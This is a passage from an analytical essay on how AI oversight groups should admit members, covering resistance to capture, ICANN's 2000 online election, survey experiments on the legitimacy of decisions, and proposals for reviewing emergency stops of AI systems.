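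Ronin and Drift also count against the claim that vetting prevents capture. Defenders of vetting can argue that both groups were badly designed, since one company controlled most of the signatures needed at Ronin and two people were enough at Drift. A council like Arbitrum's, where nine of twelve members had to approve the freeze, would have been harder to deceive. That is a good argument for high thresholds and independent members, but checking each member's honesty would not have been enough, because honest people can be deceived. Auditors' dependence on AI companies and the shared incentives at Malmstrom suggest that capture can also happen without an outside attacker.

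The Croatian and Serbian comparison points to a narrower claim that seems more plausible: openness helps when newcomers can reach positions of power and rules limit their authority once there. But the comparison concerns an encyclopedia, where a faction's mistakes stay visible and editors can correct them years later, whereas an oversight group might get only one chance to stop a dangerous system.

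To settle the dispute, researchers would have to choose a sample of groups before knowing which would fail, then follow them for years. They would need to record each group's admission policy, voting rule and turnout, how many independent organisations held its votes, and what an attacker could gain. They would also need confidential reports of failed attacks, because groups have little reason to publicise them.

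A study comparing open and vetted groups would have to be large. If vetted groups failed at a rate of 2% a year and open ones at 4%, researchers would need nearly 1,200 group-years of data on each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get this by following 100 groups of each kind for about 12 years.

Groups that change their membership rules could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could compare the share of disputed Polymarket results before and after UMA began vetting its proposers, ideally alongside a similar service that made no change. That would test the vetting of proposers, but testing the vetting of voting members would require staged attacks on groups that had agreed to take part. Outside teams with equal budgets could try to control a harmless test decision by deceiving the key holders of vetted groups and by buying or recruiting majorities in open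 ones. The groups would need to guard comparable decisions and use similar thresholds, because differences in either might otherwise explain the results.

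## Does open admission make a decision more legitimate?

An oversight group can resist capture and still face people who deny its right to decide. A company ordered to stop its system may look for ways around the order, and a foreign government may ignore it. Advocates of open pools expect such people to accept a decision more readily if they could have joined the group that made it.

Surveys cannot settle whether a group has the right to decide, because that is a normative question. Ford's view that every living person deserves a vote online would be no weaker if most people disagreed with it. Whether people accept the group's decisions is a separate, empirical question, and it can have a different answer. The public might accept a group that has deceived it, or defy one with a strong claim to authority.

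### By the people, for the people, with the people

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. "Input" legitimacy comes from the people's participation in a decision, and "output" legitimacy comes from results that serve them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2012) added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the process between participation and results. She judges that process by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation it is. The three admission policies are strong on different measures.

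| Admission policy | Who takes part | How the process runs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pool | Strong in principle, weaker if volunteers are unusual or false | Open to view, but thousands of pseudonymous members are hard to hold to account | Slow, and at risk from false participants |
| Vetted membership | Weak, because outsiders cannot join | Named members can explain themselves, but much depends on the gatekeeper | Best chance of a quick, competent decision |
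| Mixed admission | Moderate, because many can enter but few get a seat | Easy to check if the draw is public and the quotas are simple | Depends on how well members prepare before an emergency |

A vetted group has to rely mainly on its results for legitimacy, and so do California's proposals for shutting down AI models, which officials wrote with four outside experts. But good results are hard to recognise. If a group halts a dangerous system in time, the disaster never happens, and critics can call the stop a false alarm. If it keeps a safe system running, nothing happens either, and it gets little credit. Process therefore matters more for an oversight group than for a water company, whose customers can see whether the taps work. A corrupt process can discredit even a representative and competent group, though a fair one may not be enough to win people over.

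### ICANN's election of 2000

ICANN now selects the volunteers for its key ceremonies, but it once let internet users elect part of its board. The original plan gave nine seats to technical and commercial interests and nine to individual users. At first ICANN appointed all nine of the users' directors itself. Many users thought it had a "legitimacy deficit" as a result, according to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, an American nonprofit that observes elections. In 2000 ICANN opened five of the nine seats, one for each region, to a worldwide online vote.

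Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could register for free. In ICANN's *At Large Membership* (2000), staff described the programme as an experiment. *ICANN Swamped With At-Large Registrations* (Afzali, 2000) reported that staff expected about 10,000 registrations, but 158,000 people applied between February and the end of July. The late rush overwhelmed the server. In a statement that ICANN published, the observers said that an unknown number of people, "quite possibly in the thousands", could not register. Computerworld New Zealand's *ICANN closes off membership scramble* reported that ICANN closed registration on the planned date despite calls for an extension.

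ICANN then mailed a personal code to each applicant, who had to enter it online to become a member. About 76,000 did so. Some of the others had lost interest, and some never received their letters, which ICANN had addressed only in the Latin alphabet. In October, 34,035 members voted, about 45% of the membership and 22% of those who had applied.

| Region | Members | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
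| Asia/Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh, Japan |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | Andy Müller-Maguhn, Germany |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach, United States |
| Latin America/Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos, Brazil |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | Nii Quaynor, Ghana |

A vote in Africa carried more than 130 times the weight of one in Asia and the Pacific. The designers accepted this because a single worldwide ballot might have left Africa and Latin America without a director. But the design also meant that 66 votes were enough for a majority in Africa, and 131 false participants could have outvoted every real voter there.

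National campaigns brought in many of the voters. In Germany, heavy press coverage and activist groups raised registration well above that of other European countries. Media promotion, some of it apparently sponsored by governments, also raised registration in Japan, China, Korea and Taiwan. A Japanese company and some Japanese government agencies also appear to have solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. The Carter Center heard this second-hand and named neither the company nor the candidate. The nationalist appeals troubled the Center, though voters who knew little about the candidates could hardly avoid considering nationality.

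Somebody also appears to have registered people in batches in Asia, so one person may have been voting for many. The postal codes made this harder but didn't prevent it, because several members could share an address. The Carter Center concluded that nobody could properly assess the integrity of the voter list. It suggested that ICANN had relied largely on good faith, and that some people saw the low stakes as the real safeguard. A group whose votes could shut down a company's most valuable AI system would not have low stakes to protect it.

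The observers called voter registration "seriously flawed" but still thought it a valid basis for the election, which they considered largely open, competitive and transparent. They noted that candidates and voters seemed to accept the results without serious complaint, and thought the new directors gave the board more legitimacy. The report's author acknowledged that he had served on the committee that designed the election, so he was partly assessing his own work.

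### Failed, or abandoned too soon?

The voters elected some of ICANN's critics to its board. Auerbach, a network engineer at Cisco, had accused ICANN's management of colluding with special interests, according to InternetNews' *ICANN Names Names*. Müller-Maguhn belonged to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The five winners were a minority on the 19-member board, CBS News (2000) reported, so a faction that won all five elected seats could not have controlled ICANN.

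A committee chaired by Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, recommended in 2001 that ICANN continue the elections but limit the vote to people who held a domain name. Officials could have checked voters against domain records, but most internet users would have lost their vote, and anyone could have bought more than one name. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, proposed ending the elections instead, arguing in early 2002 that an election among unknown, self-selected voters was fatally flawed. The board agreed, and that December it adopted bylaws under which a nominating committee chose eight directors. Individual users got an advisory committee, which much later gained the right to choose one voting director.

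Those who think openness failed can point to the unverifiable list, the national campaigns and an electorate of 34,000, which could hardly represent the hundreds of millions of people who already used the internet. Better servers would not have solved any of these problems, and higher stakes would have made manipulation more tempting.

Those who think ICANN gave up too soon can argue that most of the visible failures were ordinary mistakes in a first attempt. The Carter Center recommended larger servers, more languages, reminders to applicants and an experienced contractor to manage the voter list, but ICANN never tested these changes in a second election. ICANN had also made campaigning harder by refusing to release voters' names, a decision that HPCwire (2000) says it justified on privacy grounds. The board also had an interest in ending the elections, because its critics had won seats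 in them. Auerbach had to sue ICANN in 2002 to inspect its corporate records, and he won.

The evidence supports the second view on administration and the first on identity. ICANN could probably have run a smoother election in 2002, but it had no reliable way to check that each voter was a different person. Computers around the world still rely on ICANN's root, but this may only be because leaving it would be impractical, so ICANN's later record doesn't settle the argument. Compliance with an AI oversight group that controlled the chips might be just as hard to interpret, since companies would obey it whether or not they thought it had the right to give orders.

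### Do people care who decided?

Survey experiments can separate acceptance of a decision from the lack of an alternative. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments in Sweden. In the one with a national sample, 1,001 adults said whether their municipality should ban begging. Each then read that either the local council or a referendum had decided the matter. The decision and the decision-maker were both assigned at random.

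People's willingness to accept a decision, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.416 higher when they got the decision they wanted. It was 0.024 higher with a referendum than with a council vote, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even at the top of the margin of error, about 0.06, the effect of the procedure would have been only a seventh as large as the effect of the result.

People did consider the referendum fairer, by 0.123, and those who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision. But getting the result they wanted raised their rating of the process by 0.258, about twice as much. People who like a decision tend to think the procedure was fair, whatever it was. An oversight group's supporters and critics could therefore argue about its membership rules when they actually disagree about whether to stop the system.

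Most of the other experiments used high-school pupils, and nine of them involved real money. The researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 and had each class choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and keeping it for a party. In one version, the experimenters made pupils vote again after the first vote went against the option they themselves favoured. Fair treatment then raised acceptance by 0.135, more than half the effect of getting the preferred result (0.249). Open bias by the people in charge may therefore affect acceptance far more than the choice between two respectable procedures.

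Two of the Swedish experiments bear on mixed admission because they compared representatives chosen by lottery with elected ones. The method of selection had no clear overall effect on acceptance in either experiment, although in one it changed how fair pupils thought the process was. Designers therefore have some reason to choose between a lottery and an election on security grounds. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two further survey experiments, in which a favourable outcome also made a decision much more acceptable, while people's influence over the decision generally did not.

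#### What the losers think

People who get the decision they want have little reason to question how it was made. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, therefore studied only people who didn't get the decision they wanted. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then described to each a fictional process that ended in the opposite of what that person wanted. Parliament made the final decision in half the cases, and voters made it by referendum in the other half. In two-thirds of all cases, a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation.

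| Change in the process | Effect on perceived fairness (0–10) | Effect on acceptance (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |
| Assembly whose recommendation became the decision | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose recommendation decision-makers rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |

The referendum's effect on acceptance is about 0.12 when converted to the Swedish scale. That is several times the Swedish estimate, but less than a third of the effect of getting the preferred outcome in Sweden. The two studies differ in country, issue and sample, and the Irish one leaves out winners, so neither figure is obviously the right one for AI. Germann and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, whom an oversight group might particularly want to win over.

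The Irish results support broad participation, but they weaken the case for an open pool that only advises. If a public panel votes to restart an AI system and officials overrule it, having consulted the panel may add almost no legitimacy among people on the losing side. The Irish assemblies were also random samples of the population, so they could show what most citizens want in a way that a pool of volunteers cannot. *Majority representation and legitimacy* (2022), based on a survey experiment in the European Union, argues that people care whether a decision reflects what the majority wants, even when they disagree with it.

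Other research suggests people care about membership whatever the results. Democratic Audit's *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018) describes an experiment with imaginary public commissions. The researchers varied whether the members were elected representatives, local government delegates or independent experts, how much of the process was public, and how far a project ran over budget. They found that people valued democratic procedures independently of the outcome. This is consistent with the Swedish results, because someone can prefer one kind of commission and still reject a decision that goes against them.

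The comparison also depends on what an open pool would replace. Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that researchers should compare participatory processes with how representatives decide now, rather than with an ideal of how citizens should behave. In AI, a company now often makes the decisions about its own product. An unrepresentative pool might still look fairer than that, but so might a vetted group with no ties to the company.

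None of these experiments varied who was allowed to join the deciding body, and none involved an urgent danger. They are reasonable evidence that a fairer procedure will not make most people happy with a decision that goes against them, but weaker evidence about how people would react to an AI shutdown.

### An open call in Brussels and a panel at the UN

Two recent AI bodies used open calls in different ways. Neither can stop a system, but both show who complains about admission and why.

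The European Union's AI Act led to a voluntary code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models. In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office invited interested people and organisations to help draft it, and hundreds joined. They could comment on successive drafts in four working groups, but independent experts appointed by the AI Office chaired the groups and wrote the text. Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

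Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor corporate lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. Groups representing authors and publishers later said the final text ignored much of their advice. The best answer to the first complaint is that the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite all model providers to help draw up such codes, and gives civil society, academics and others a supporting role. The companies would also have to carry out the code's commitments, so the drafters needed to know what was feasible.

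That answer explains why the companies were there, but not why they needed meetings that others could not attend. Publishing full minutes would have met part of the objection. Special access also did not guarantee that the companies would accept the finished code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Anyone could apply to take part, but the chairs drafted the text, so the dispute shifted from who was admitted to who had influence. The same dispute could arise in an oversight pool that let everyone send heartbeats but gave some members private briefings from the developer.

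In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on the technology's risks and benefits. Many experts applied through an open call, the Secretary-General proposed a small group of them, and the Assembly appointed the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, much like the IETF's limit for its nominating committee.

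The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026 and accused the UN of exceeding its mandate. It was mainly objecting to the UN having such a body at all, and a different way of choosing members would probably not have answered that objection. Supporters could reply that the panel cannot make rules, because the Assembly had limited it to reports that inform policy without prescribing it. That reply would not be available to an international group with power over data centres, which would therefore face a much stronger form of the same objection.

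### Stop now, answer for it later

A group that has an hour to stop an AI system cannot consult the public first. It might earn acceptance afterwards if it explains its decision and lets others review it. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers who met behind closed doors could make their decisions considerably more legitimate in people's eyes by carefully explaining them afterwards. Opening the whole process to the public worked better only when the discussion was respectful and well argued. A frantic meeting about a failing AI system might not meet that standard, so a group could reasonably decide in private and publish its reasons the next day.

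Giving reasons may not satisfy people who lost money or a service they depended on, and a group can write a persuasive account of its own mistake. Review by other people who can reverse the decision is a stronger safeguard. British emergency law works roughly this way. Ministers can make regulations at once, but these lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Arbitrum's council similarly froze the stolen money and let token holders decide what to do with it.

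An oversight group could copy this by making every stop expire after a week unless a larger panel, drawn by lot from the public, voted to extend it. The Irish results suggest that the panel's vote should be binding. The panel would also need access to the evidence and to experts on both sides, because letting the stop expire could restart a dangerous system. When the danger is extreme, that risk is a serious argument against automatic expiry, and the stop could instead stay in force until the panel voted to lift it.

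Later review is a much poorer substitute for broad membership when the group decides not to stop a system. A panel can reverse a mistaken stop and a court can award compensation, but neither can undo a catastrophe caused by a system that was left running. If the overseers are too reluctant to act, broad membership or an independent alarm has to correct for this before the harm occurs.

An experiment could test whether review can replace broad membership. Researchers would first ask people whether they wanted a hypothetical AI service to keep running. Those who said yes would then read that an oversight group had shut it down overnight. The researchers would randomly assign each of them to one of four accounts:

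- a vetted group ordered the stop and gave no reasons;
- a vetted group ordered it and published its reasons the next day;
- a vetted group ordered it, and a randomly selected public panel with binding power upheld it a week later;
- an open pool ordered it and gave no reasons.

Participants would rate their acceptance from 0 to 10. They could also answer the six questions in *Towards a multifaceted measure of perceived legitimacy of participatory governance* (2023), two each on participation, process and results. If the answers varied as much as they did in Ireland, about 420 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between any two groups. If acceptance after the panel's review was no more than half a point below acceptance of the open pool's decision, that would support later review as a substitute. The researchers should set that margin in advance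 and would need enough people to rule out a larger shortfall, because failing to find a difference would not prove that the two were equal.

Half the participants in each group could then learn that the danger had been real, and the other half that it was a false alarm. The responses to the false alarm matter more in practice, since an oversight group that has made one mistaken stop will need people to obey the next. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do, so a follow-up could use a real but inessential AI tool in many workplaces where staff had consented in advance to occasional halts. Researchers would randomly assign each workplace to an oversight arrangement, halt the tool for a day, and count how many people tried to get around the stop.
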